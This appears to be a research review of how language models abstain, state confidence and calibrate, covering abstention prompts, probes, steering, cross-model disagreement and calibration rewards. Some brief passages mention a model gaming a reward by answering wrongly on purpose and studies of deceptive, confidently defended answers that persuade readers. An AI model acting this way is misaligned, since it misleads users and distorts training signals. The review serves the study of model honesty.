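I-CALM is a prompt with three parts. The first is a set of payoffs, usually 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". With these payoffs, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 70%. The second part is a request for the model's confidence as a number from 0 to 1. The third is a list of five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence.

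Zong and colleagues measure how well abstention targets errors with

targeting = share of wrong answers withheld − share of right answers withheld

On 14,267 factual questions from the PopQA dataset, GPT-5 mini withheld 63.6% of the answers it would have got wrong and 19.2% of those it would have got right. The difference between these rates gives a score of 0.444, on a scale where declining at random scores 0 and withholding every error and nothing else scores 1. The difference is large, but the model's confidence also differed between the two groups of answers.

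The closest the study comes to adjusting for confidence is a comparison at matched coverage. If a model chooses to answer 56% of the questions, for example, its choices are compared with ranking all its answers by stated confidence and keeping the top 56%. If the model's choices screen out wrong answers better than the ranking does, and the answers and scores come from the same run, the choices must reflect something about correctness that the score lacks. The table shows the targeting scores, including those for SimpleQA-Verified, a harder set of 1,000 questions.

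| Model | PopQA: own choices | PopQA: ranking by confidence | SimpleQA-Verified: own choices | SimpleQA-Verified: ranking by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.444 | 0.482 | 0.108 | 0.225 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.380 | 0.328 | 0.092 | 0.084 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.490 | 0.275 | 0.273 | 0.061 |

The average relative gain on PopQA is 28.7%, but GPT-5 mini lost 8%, while Gemini gained 16% and Llama, a small model from 2024, gained 78%. On the harder questions, GPT-5 mini's own choices did only about half as well as the ranking.

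The scores in the ranking also came from a different prompt, which asked for confidence but did not include the payoffs or the principles. So the comparison shows which procedure works better, but not whether a model's choices contain more information than the score it gave alongside them. The two prompts also led to different answers. The published rates imply that Llama's answers, including its best guesses, were right about 27% of the time with I-CALM and 30% with the other prompt.

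A calculation that Zong and colleagues made for another purpose comes closer to the comparison needed. To find a cut-off that would limit the error rate, they filtered GPT-5 mini's answers by the confidence it stated under the I-CALM prompt. One cut-off kept 58% of the answers in the test data, and 34% of those were wrong. When the model chose for itself whether to answer under the same prompt, it kept 56.4%, and 35.5% of those were wrong. The filter's targeting score is about 0.49, against 0.444 for the model's choices. These results show no sign that GPT-5 mini's choices contained more information about correctness than its stated confidence.

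Even this comparison is hard to interpret, because the model stated its confidence in a best guess only after writing "I don't know" and may have given a low number to match the refusal. In Zong and colleagues' histograms, GPT-5 mini's withheld guesses cluster near 30% confidence. GPT-4o mini's cluster near 30% and 50%, while most of the answers it gave, including many wrong ones, are between 90% and 100%. With so little overlap, there are few answers at the same confidence to compare. The study does not tabulate abstention rates for right and wrong answers at equal stated confidence.

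Zong and colleagues also tested how the prompt affects abstention by removing one part of I-CALM at a time and running GPT-5 mini on PopQA again.

| Prompt | Questions answered | Wrong among answered | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 43% | 0.33 |
| Without principles | 68% | 42% | 0.38 |
| Without the request for confidence | 25% | 26% | 0.30 |

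Asking for a confidence score more than doubled the share of questions the model answered. If a researcher collects the score and the decision in one reply, the model may therefore decide differently than it would have without being asked for a score. The principles reduced the number of answers even though they included no threshold, and calibration hardly changed.

Announced penalties had little effect, in line with the results of Wang and colleagues. Without the principles, GPT-5 mini withheld 48% of its wrong answers when the penalty for an error was 1 point and 47% when it was 100. When declining earned 40 points and a right answer earned 1, the model should have declined every question, but it still gave about two-thirds of the answers it would have got right.

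Zong and colleagues also divided the PopQA questions by popularity, measured by monthly views of the answer's Wikipedia page. The abstention rates below are for GPT-4o mini with the full prompt, calculated from the published results.

| Questions | Declined, all | Declined, answer would be right | Declined, answer would be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular third | 38% | 19% | 58% |
| Least popular third | 60% | 15% | 72% |

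GPT-4o mini withheld slightly fewer right answers on obscure questions than on popular ones, which suggests that obscurity did not simply make it more cautious. It seems to have detected its errors about obscure facts more easily. GPT-5 mini behaved more as if it had become stricter on obscure questions. Adding the principles reduced the share of right answers it gave by 13.0 percentage points on the least popular questions and 8.6 on the most popular. Neither comparison holds confidence constant, and the popularity of an answer is only a rough guide to how familiar the name in the question is.

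### Topics and types of question

Models abstain much more on some types of question than on others. Kirichenko and colleagues tested models on 20 datasets and measured how often each model abstained on questions that called for it. The rate was nearly 100% on a set of questions whose answers nobody knows, and close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions that can lack necessary information. They define abstention broadly, so a reply that adds caveats or answers only part of the question can count.

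We can infer little from these differences about abstention at equal confidence, because the study did not measure confidence. Some of the differences may be due to wording. Questions about the unknowable often sound alike, and training may have taught the models to decline them, whereas a medical question with a missing detail looks like an ordinary medical question. Wagner's finding that vocabulary alone identifies many unanswerable questions is compatible with this explanation, but it doesn't show that models identify them by vocabulary.

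More accurate models abstained more reliably on mathematics problems with missing information, but less reliably on questions about events after their training. Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters had nearly the same average abstention rate.

Additional training for reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average in two models. They often filled in missing information themselves, or gave a definite answer even after expressing doubt in their reasoning. The models date from 2025 or earlier. The language model that judged whether a reply was an abstention agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

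Madhusudhan et al. (2024) chose the topics for *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* partly by how often they appear in training data. Their 2,900 multiple-choice questions include 900 on Carnatic music, the classical music of southern India. Every question has the option "I Don't Know/None of the above". In half of the questions, the researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong one, which made this option correct.

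The table shows results for the music questions under an ordinary prompt and a prompt that warned of the consequences of errors. The refusal rates for answerable questions are calculated from the overall rates.

| Model | Ordinary prompt: declined unanswerable | Ordinary prompt: declined answerable | With warning: declined unanswerable | With warning: declined answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 33% | 8% | 51% | 17% |
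| GPT-4 32K | 23% | 3% | 45% | 13% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 27% | 12% | 65% | 41% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1% | 0% | 10% | 2% |

All four models declined unanswerable questions more often than answerable ones, but under the ordinary prompt they failed to decline most of them. Choosing the abstention option can also reflect either doubt about the answer or certainty that every other option is wrong.

Madhusudhan and colleagues found that models abstained well on simple factual questions but much worse on reasoning, problem-solving and topics that are rare in training data. They also asked models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 and turned low-confidence answers into refusals, but they didn't compare topics at the same confidence level. On the answerable music questions, GPT-4 Turbo gave a wrong answer 44% of the time and declined 8% of the time. As with hallucination rates, we can't tell from these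 figures alone whether the model was overconfident or had a low confidence threshold for answering.

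## Does stated confidence track being right or being ready to commit?

In most models tested so far, stated confidence is a better predictor of whether the model will answer than of whether the answer is right. This may explain an odd result in the abstention study by Kumaran and colleagues, where stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones but still helped predict refusals. In a June 2026 follow-up, Kumaran concluded that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready a model is to commit to its answer. The evidence is good for models that answer without reasoning and weaker for reasoning models. Readiness to commit is also only one interpretation, because a mistaken belief that the answer is right could produce much the same pattern.

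### Answering first and deciding later

In the earlier study, the option to decline appeared alongside the possible answers. Kumaran instead had the model answer the question first. In a new request, the model saw the question and its answer, and rated how likely the answer was to be correct. In another request, it saw the same question and answer, and decided whether to give the answer to the user or abstain. The model didn't see its confidence rating when it decided, so it couldn't simply follow the number it had given.

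Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B answered without reasoning. They took SimpleQA with four options per question and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with ten options per question. The reasoning models were Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, gpt-oss-120b, and Qwen3 235B with its reasoning switched on. They took the same two tests and also answered difficult questions from SuperGPQA (a graduate-level test) and Humanity's Last Exam.

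Every model rated its confidence in its answers using ten phrases from "no chance" to "almost certain", and the non-reasoning models also gave numbers from 0 to 100. Kumaran compared these ratings with token-probability confidence, which was rescaled using separate questions. The prompt for the final decision repeated the earlier study's warning that some questions had no correct option. The non-reasoning models were also tested with a neutral prompt that left out the warning, and this lowered GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%.

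### The decision-truth gap

Kumaran's main measure compares how well a score predicts two outcomes for the same answers:

decision-truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

The table shows the results for SimpleQA with the warning in the prompt, using the phrases as the measure of stated confidence. The AUROC for abstention is the chance that a randomly chosen answer the model gives has a higher score than a randomly chosen one it withholds. A positive gap means the score predicts the decision better than it predicts correctness.

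| Model | Stated: correctness | Stated: abstention | Gap | Token probability: correctness | Token probability: abstention | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | +0.23 | 0.62 | 0.77 | +0.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.80 | +0.26 | 0.66 | 0.64 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.71 | +0.12 | 0.74 | 0.85 | +0.10 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.56 | 0.65 | +0.10 | 0.73 | 0.67 | −0.06 |

Gemma 4's stated confidence was almost useless for finding its errors, but it predicted fairly well which answers the model would withhold. Across all 46 combinations of model, test, prompt and rating scale, the gap between how well stated confidence predicted withholding and how well it predicted errors averaged +0.16. For token-probability confidence, the average gap over 23 combinations was not distinguishable from zero, although Gemma 3 and GPT-4o had clear positive gaps on SimpleQA.

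A positive gap can arise even when a score measures only the chance of being right. Suppose a calibrated model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 100 at 50%, and uses only its confidence to decide which to withhold, rejecting every answer below 60%. Its confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, so the AUROC for abstention is 1. But 10 of the answers at 90% are wrong and 50 of those at 50% are right, so the AUROC for correctness is only about 0.74, which makes the gap +0.26.

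The same thing happens with any graded score that a model compares with a threshold, because the threshold turns the score directly into a decision but does not determine whether the answer is true. Kumaran acknowledges this and relies on a further test.

### Removing what the two scores share

The test treats token-probability confidence as a measure of the model's evidence for its answer. Kumaran fitted a straight line that predicts stated confidence from it:

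stated confidence = a + b × token-probability confidence + residual

The residual is the part of the rating that token probability doesn't account for. For example, if the line predicts a rating of 80% for two answers and the model rates them at 95% and 65%, their residuals are +15 and −15 points. If residuals predict which answers the model withholds but not which are wrong, the rating must contain something that affects the decision to withhold an answer but is unrelated to correctness.

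Kumaran also ran the test in reverse, removing the part of token-probability confidence that stated confidence could predict. The table gives median AUROCs for the phrase ratings, across the four non-reasoning models and two tests.

| What remains of each score | Correctness | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Token-probability confidence | 0.69 | 0.63 |

Both remainders predicted abstention, in line with the earlier finding that each score adds to the other. Only the remainder of token-probability confidence also predicted correctness. Also controlling for question difficulty on SimpleQA changed little, so the remainder of stated confidence is probably not just a reaction to hard questions.

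The size of the effect varied between models. Gemma 4's phrases kept about 90% of their power to predict abstention on SimpleQA, measured as AUROC above 0.5. GPT-4o's phrases kept only 17%, so most of their link with abstention came from information they shared with token probability. When GPT-4o stated its confidence in numbers instead, those numbers kept 52%.

The correctness figure of 0.49 is probably too low because of how the residual ranks answers with the same rating. Among such answers, the residual falls as token probability rises, so it ranks them in reverse order of token probability. When Gemma 4 rated its MMLU-Pro answers with numbers, 98.6% of the ratings were 100. The residual's AUROC for correctness was 0.22, close to the 0.20 that would result from fully reversing the token-probability ranking, which had an AUROC of 0.80. Kumaran sets this case aside as unusable, but the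 phrase ratings also cluster near the top of their scale, so the same effect may have lowered the AUROCs of their residuals.

Kumaran treats AUROCs below 0.5 as evidence that the extra part of stated confidence can be higher on wrong answers than on right ones. Clustered ratings are a simpler explanation. They would lower the AUROC for abstention too, so the difference between 0.64 for abstention and 0.49 for correctness may still be real. Regressions that don't rely on this ranking also support the main result. When they used all the scores to predict correctness, token-probability confidence alone accounted for 42% to 87% of the explained variation, and the phrases alone for at most 13%.

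### Readiness or mistaken belief?

The residual test doesn't distinguish readiness to commit from a mistaken estimate of correctness. Suppose a model re-evaluates its answer and forms one estimate of whether it is right, with errors unrelated to the token probabilities. The model reports this estimate as its confidence and also uses it to decide whether to abstain. The residual would then predict abstention but not correctness, even though the model only reported and acted on its estimate of correctness.

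Kumaran's argument against this explanation holds only if errors in the rating don't carry over to the decision. They easily could, because the rating and decision prompts show the model the same question and answer in almost the same words, while the token probabilities come from the earlier prompt in which the model chose its answer. Kumaran accepts that an inaccurate estimate can still count as confidence. The test therefore supports the narrower conclusion that stated confidence and the decision to abstain share a component that is a poor indicator of whether the answer is right.

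The prompt used to measure the token-probability score also matters. Kim and Kang found that, for the same answers, the score's average AUROC was 0.568 when measured after a bare question and 0.757 when measured in the prompt that had produced the answers. Kumaran used the better option, the original prompt, for the non-reasoning models. Even so, the score may miss evidence about correctness that stated confidence contains.

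This is a serious problem for the reasoning models. Their stated confidence had a positive gap in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16. But token-probability confidence was available for only seven of these, and in four of the seven it was worse than stated confidence at identifying right answers. For Qwen3 on MMLU-Pro, for example, the AUROC was 0.54 for token probability and 0.70 for stated confidence. The final probabilities of such models can fail to reflect earlier uncertainty.

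Removing such a weak score leaves most of the evidence about correctness in the rating. Kumaran also removed the part of stated confidence that could be predicted from whether the answer was right, and the remainder kept a median of 87% of the original power to predict abstention. This shows that stated confidence is related to the decision to abstain beyond its link to correctness. The remainder may still reflect the model's evidence, since a model can have strong evidence for a wrong answer.

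### What the model has computed by the end of its answer

An earlier study by Kumaran and colleagues investigated when stated confidence arises. A model might assess its answer only when someone asks for a rating, or it might do so as soon as it has answered and retrieve the result later. The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions.

Researchers changed Gemma's later confidence rating by steering its activations at the line break just after its answer. Steering just before the answer, or one token after the line break, had no such effect. When they copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence answer to a high-confidence one, the rating fell, even though the question and answer stayed the same.

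They also blocked the flow of information between parts of the text. With a short prompt, blocking information from the question and answer to the position where the model produced its rating had no more effect than blocking an unrelated position. Blocking information from the line break just after the answer changed about 21% of ratings, against about 10% in the control. Gemma therefore seems to assess its answer before it is asked for a rating, and to store the result. Experiments on a smaller Qwen model and the reasoning model Magistral Small also pointed to the position just after the answer.

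Token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, and the activations at the line break explained 38%. Activations that explain more of a model's ratings don't necessarily predict better whether its answers are correct. Kumaran's June study tested what such activations predict.

The study recorded the activations of Gemma 4 31B just after each SimpleQA answer, before any mention of abstention. It then trained one probe to predict whether Gemma would later withhold the answer and another to predict whether the answer was right. The table compares the AUROCs of these probes with those of all the confidence scores combined and those of probes at the end of the question.

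| Source of the prediction | Later decision | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the end of the question, before the options | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Activations just after the answer | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| All confidence scores combined | about 0.82 | about 0.66 |

Gemma's state just after answering contained much information about its later decision, including some that none of the confidence scores contained. The results for Gemma 3 were similar, at 0.95 for the decision and 0.64 for correctness.

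Gemma always chose its most probable response, so whether it abstained depended entirely on the question, the answer and a fixed prompt. The activations could therefore contain the assessment on which its decision would later depend, even if Gemma had not decided to abstain before it was told that it could.

Kumaran argues that this signal arises mainly after the model answers, because the probe was much weaker at the end of the question. But Gemma reads the options after the question and before answering, so the signal could have arisen before it chose one. In the earlier abstention study, most of the unexplained signal that predicted Gemma 3's refusals appeared before it answered, apparently while it read the options.

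In Gemma 4's activations, the probe direction for the decision to withhold an answer was almost perpendicular to the one for correctness (cosine similarity −0.01). This is weak evidence that the two are separate, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, a poorly estimated direction will usually be nearly perpendicular to any other. Gemma's behaviour is more informative. It withheld 14% of its right answers and 17% of its wrong ones, so its decisions had little to do with correctness on these questions.

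### Changing the decision through stated confidence

Kumaran used activation steering to test whether the internal state behind stated confidence affects abstention. Kumaran computed one steering vector as the difference between Gemma 4's average activations after 100 answers with high stated confidence and after 100 with low, and a second in the same way using token-probability confidence. The two vectors only partly overlapped, with a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48 depending on the layer.

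Kumaran then removed the overlap. If s is the stated-confidence vector and t is the token-probability vector scaled to length 1, the part specific to stated confidence is

s − (s · t) × t

where s · t is how far s extends in the direction of t. The result is perpendicular to t, so adding it to the activations doesn't move them along the token-probability vector.

When Kumaran added this vector at the moment of decision to push Gemma towards low confidence, Gemma abstained more often. Pushing it towards high confidence reduced abstention slightly, but the baseline rate was only about 15%. The part specific to token probability also changed abstention, so each score seems to have its own link to the decision inside the model.

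The experiment compared steering with no steering, so part of the increase in abstention could come from disturbing the model. Steering in the other direction had the opposite effect, which makes this less likely. As in the earlier steering experiment, though, the vector may represent a tendency to abstain as well as confidence. Kumaran tested only Gemma 4 in this way because the two vectors were too similar in Gemma 3, with a cosine similarity of about 0.80.

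### Evidence from other studies

Several independent studies support the separation between stated confidence and correctness. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) also found nearly perpendicular directions for the two, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. The relation changed greatly with the prompt. In one comparison, it was +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence together. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes of open models' activations gave better confidence estimates than the models' own ratings in all three subject areas tested. Models' activations can therefore contain useful information about their accuracy that their ratings leave out.

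A model's stated confidence and the probability it assigns to its answer can move in opposite directions. *Not One Belief* (2026) tracked both in a small Qwen model during conversations about trivia. In one condition, the answer's probability rose but stated confidence did not in 172 of 200 cases, and in 51 of those stated confidence fell. The two scores also disagreed in other models, though the patterns differed.

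There is also evidence that readiness to answer starts building before a model writes anything. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models on answerable and unanswerable questions. They measured each model's preference just before its first word:

margin = highest logit of a token that starts an answer − highest logit of a token that starts a refusal

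A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The margin matched what the models did in 97.6% of cases, and it was positive for 27% of unanswerable questions. Components in earlier layers pushed the models towards answering, and components in later layers pushed against answering, often too weakly to prevent it.

Making the components that favour answering ten times stronger almost eliminated refusals of answerable questions, but making those that favour abstention even a thousand times stronger hardly reduced the number of unanswerable questions the models answered. Unlike in Kumaran's study, the models made these decisions before they had produced an answer, so a model's state after answering may be only part of what makes it commit.

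Steering a model to abstain more in general doesn't reliably target its errors either. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that confident errors began to turn into refusals only when the steering was strong enough to affect right answers too. At one strength, Llama's abstention rose by 40 percentage points on confident errors and by 33 on right answers.

Other results suggest that confidence is not a general readiness to commit. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025), models often placed bets that contradicted the confidence they had reported or shown, sometimes betting in the opposite direction. When a user challenged them, they also defended low-confidence answers and abandoned high-confidence ones. Kumaran's result may therefore apply to whether a model shows or withholds an answer, but not to every kind of commitment to that answer.

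The cause of the separation is unknown. Kumaran suggests that later training may reward signals that control a model's caution and style without tying them closely to correctness, but did not test this. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) provides some indirect support. It measured how strongly a model would defend an answer separately from how strongly the model reported believing it. Training on preferences increased how strongly the model would defend an answer but hardly changed its reported belief. The study concerned deceptive answers, though, so the result may not apply to ordinary mistakes.

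### What "95% sure" tells a user

Someone who reads "95% sure" will expect the answer to be right 19 times out of 20. Whether that expectation is reasonable depends heavily on the questions. In Kumaran's study, Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.02 on SimpleQA, where the model was right 91% of the time, and 0.48 on Humanity's Last Exam, where it was right 32% of the time.

How well stated confidence tracks being right also depends on the question format. Gemma 3's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71 on open trivia questions in the earlier study of how confidence arises, but only 0.56 on SimpleQA, where some wrong options closely resembled the right one.

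Stated confidence seems to be an especially poor guide for choosing between plausible answers to the same question. Kim and Kang gave models a correct answer and another model's wrong answer, and asked them to rate each. The correct answer's rating was only 5.6 percentage points higher on average. It was lower in 22% of pairs and equal in 46%. Yet across different questions, the models' ratings of their own answers had an average AUROC of 0.70. A high rating may therefore be better evidence that the model can handle the question than that this particular answer is right.

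A user also sees only the answers that the model chose to give. Among answers with the same later decision (to give or withhold the answer), correctness explained 0.2% to 5% of the variation in the non-reasoning models' phrase ratings and 3% to 25% of the variation in token-probability confidence. Once a user knows that the model chose to give an answer, a high stated confidence may therefore add little information about whether it is correct.

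A firm statement may make a wrong answer more persuasive without making it more likely to be true. In *Confidently Deceptive*, readers who compared deceptive answers said in 78% of cases that they would be more likely to follow the one the model was readier to defend.

Stated confidence can still be useful for ranking answers if someone has checked it on similar questions. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this use rather than treating stated confidence as a calibrated probability, and advises against using it for fine distinctions when most ratings cluster near the top of the scale. If answers rated 95% have been right 70% of the time on comparable questions, a user should treat "95% sure" as about 70%.

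## What reduces overconfidence on wrong answers?

A remedy for overconfidence should make errors easier to spot, either by lowering confidence more on wrong answers than on right ones or by making the model decline questions it would get wrong while still answering the others. Subtracting the same amount from every score can improve calibration, but it leaves the answers in the same order of confidence. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) sets a similar standard for abstention training, in which the new model should stay accurate on questions the original answered correctly and abstain on the rest.

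Comparisons between methods also need equal coverage. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives far fewer wrong answers, but the second might do just as well if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Alternatively, one can fix the error rate and compare how many questions each model answers.

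By these standards, the best results come from training small open models to report their confidence, and from pairing an accurate model with a good outside filter. The gains are usually much smaller on subjects the training did not cover.

### Rescaling the scores

Suppose a model that chooses between two options has 98% token-probability confidence in a right answer, and 90% in a wrong answer to another question. Temperature scaling that halves all the logits lowers these scores to 88% and 75%. The wrong answer's score falls further, but the order is the same, so any threshold on the new scores selects the same answers as some threshold on the old ones. Kumaran points out that the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling that preserves the order can't improve it.

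With more than two options, temperature scaling can slightly change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose a model splits its probability 70% to 30% between two options on one question, and on another gives 71% to one option and spreads the rest evenly over three. Halving the logits changes the top scores to 60% and 47%, which reverses their order. This can help or hurt discrimination, but the method isn't designed to improve it. Rescaling afterwards also doesn't change what the model does. Kumaran and colleagues found that rescaled token probabilities predicted abstention better than raw ones, but the abstentions were the same.

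Calibrating each question group separately can help the score distinguish right answers from wrong ones across groups, though it doesn't change the order of answers within each group. In the earlier example of a noisy score, 500 answers from group A and 100 from group B all had a score of 80%, but the model was right 82% of the time in group A and 70% in group B. Changing the scores to 82% for group A and 70% for group B raises the AUROC from 0.5 to about 0.55.

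Calibration error can differ a lot between groups of questions. For GPT-4o's answers to short factual questions, *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) reports an ECE of 0.35 on questions about places and 0.53 on questions about numbers, so a single correction would be too strong for places or too weak for numbers. But a separate correction for each group requires a set of answers from that group marked right or wrong. With 100 such answers and an accuracy of 70%, the estimate of accuracy has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A new topic has no correction of its own, and borrowing one can fail, as it did when Moon applied a correction fitted on trivia to obscure subjects.

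### Showing alternative answers

Considering other possible answers might make a model doubt a wrong one. Chhikara tested this on 4,326 SimpleQA questions by comparing answers given with and without four options to choose from. One option was the right answer, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the three wrong ones.

The last column of the table shows the share of answers that were right without options but wrong with them. It is calculated from the published counts.

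| Model | Accuracy: question only | Accuracy: with options | ECE: question only | ECE: with options | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 73% | 0.45 | 0.04 | 9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20% | 65% | 0.61 | 0.17 | 9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 47% | 0.75 | 0.32 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 45% | 0.80 | 0.37 | 28% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5% | 46% | 0.80 | 0.37 | 29% |

Calibration improved mostly because the options included the right answer, which made the questions easier and raised accuracy. Average confidence hardly changed. When a model is overconfident at almost every level of confidence, its average confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its ECE. By this estimate, GPT-4o's average confidence was about 80% without options and 77% with them, and GPT-4 Turbo's was about 82% in both cases.

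In ordinary use, nobody can add the right answer to the list of alternatives. When Tahermazandarani and colleagues removed it from the alternatives in medical questions, GPT-4o still gave many confident wrong answers. A fair test of the remedy would have the model write its own lists of alternatives, some of which would leave out the right answer.

Answer options can also draw a model away from an answer it would have got right. Chhikara concludes that larger models are more easily distracted because, among answers that changed between right and wrong, a larger share went from right to wrong for GPT-4o than for the smaller models. But the smaller models lost about three times as large a share of the answers they had right to begin with. The published version of the study covers nine models and three sets of questions. In its abstract, Chhikara reports that ECE fell by up to 90%, but that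 large models could become worse calibrated on easier questions.

### Comparing answers from different models

Asking one model the same question repeatedly won't expose an error that it makes every time. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked at answers with an average token probability of at least 95%. Among these, agreement between repeated answers separated right from wrong with an AUROC of only 0.535 for a Mistral model and 0.516 for a Qwen model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) included answers at all levels of confidence and still found only a weak link between agreement and correctness. The correlation did not exceed 0.6 in any of twelve combinations of model and test.

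Other models may make different mistakes. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, a study led from MIT, measure two kinds of disagreement:

self-disagreement = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

total disagreement = 1 − average similarity between its answers and those of a set of models

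Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer every time, while the other models all give answers with different meanings from that one. If similarity is 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise, the model's self-disagreement is 0 but its disagreement with the others is 1. The difference between the two measures shows how much the other models add.

The researchers tested five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. They measured self-disagreement using ten answers from one model, and total disagreement using two answers from each of the five, so both measures used the same number of answers. Total disagreement had a higher average AUROC on every task, by 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Among the 5% of answers with the least self-disagreement, the wrong ones still disagreed more with other models' answers than the right ones did.

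The AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o on SimpleQA, and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The effect on the answers a user would see was smaller. When a filter kept the 80% of HotpotQA answers with the least disagreement, accuracy was 69.2% with several models and 66.2% with one. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, accuracy fell from 75% to 73%.

Checking for disagreement between models can't catch an error that they all share, which is likely when they learned from similar data. It also wrongly flags good answers as errors when a task has many good answers, such as summarising a text. Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement was most informative on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right. On those tasks, models agree on the right answer but give different wrong ones.

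*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes a variant in which a second model reads the first model's answer without writing its own. If the second model gives the answer's tokens a low probability, the answer is more likely to be wrong. This method needs no examples marked right or wrong, though using it to reject answers would still require choosing a threshold.

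### Thresholds with statistical guarantees

A threshold chosen on held-out questions, meaning questions kept aside for this purpose, can come with a guarantee. One approach, conformal abstention, limits how often the system gives a wrong answer. In a simple version, one takes n held-out questions and chooses the lowest threshold for which

(wrong answers above the threshold + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ allowed rate

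With 999 questions and an allowed rate of 5%, up to 49 wrong answers may pass. The chance that the next question gets a wrong answer is then at most 5%.

This limit counts all questions, including those the system declines. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) stresses that it differs from the error rate among the answers given. If a system answers 20 of 100 questions and gets 5 wrong, it gives wrong answers to 5% of all questions, but 25% of the answers users receive are wrong.

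Limiting the error rate among the answers a model gives takes more data. Suppose 200 held-out answers pass a threshold fixed in advance, and 6 of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 3%, but we can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 6%. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one requires a wider margin, because that threshold may have done well partly by luck.

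Conformal guarantees also assume that new questions are exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that shuffling the two sets together would not change their statistical properties. A change of topic breaks this assumption. The guarantees don't make the confidence score better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a system whose score does this poorly can meet a strict error limit only by declining to answer nearly every question.

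### A reward for calibrated confidence

Like exam-style grading, a reward for correctness alone ignores the stated confidence, so training has no reason to make it accurate. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for miscalibration. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

reward = y − (q − y)²

The penalty is the answer's contribution to the Brier score. An answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong.

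To find the best report, suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The expected reward is

p − [p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q²] = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting the true chance that its answer is right. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. For example, if an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.49 when the model reports 70% and 0.40 when it reports 100%.

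The reward needs the correctness term. With the penalty alone, a model could give a deliberately absurd answer at 0% confidence and lose nothing, while an honest answer with a 70% chance of being right, stated at 70% confidence, would lose 0.21 on average. Under the full reward, the absurd answer scores 0 and the honest one averages 0.49. Damani and colleagues show that if the squared error were replaced with the logarithmic penalty common in forecasting, a model could again sometimes score higher by answering wrongly on purpose, because that penalty has no upper limit. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) sets out general conditions under which a reward can't be exploited this way.

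Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a version of HotpotQA with some of the supporting paragraphs removed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other tests: accuracy | Other tests: ECE | Other tests: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
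| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The new reward improved discrimination as well as calibration, with almost no loss of accuracy, so it did more than lower every confidence score. Part of the gain came from having the model reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Without that step, the model trained with the new reward had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA. Adding the step to the model trained for correctness alone reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward mattered more than the reasoning step.

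The average error of 0.21 on the other tests is still large. Training on mathematics gave similar results. It lowered ECE on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10, but ECE on other subjects was 0.25. A short round of imitation training beforehand improved calibration further but lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

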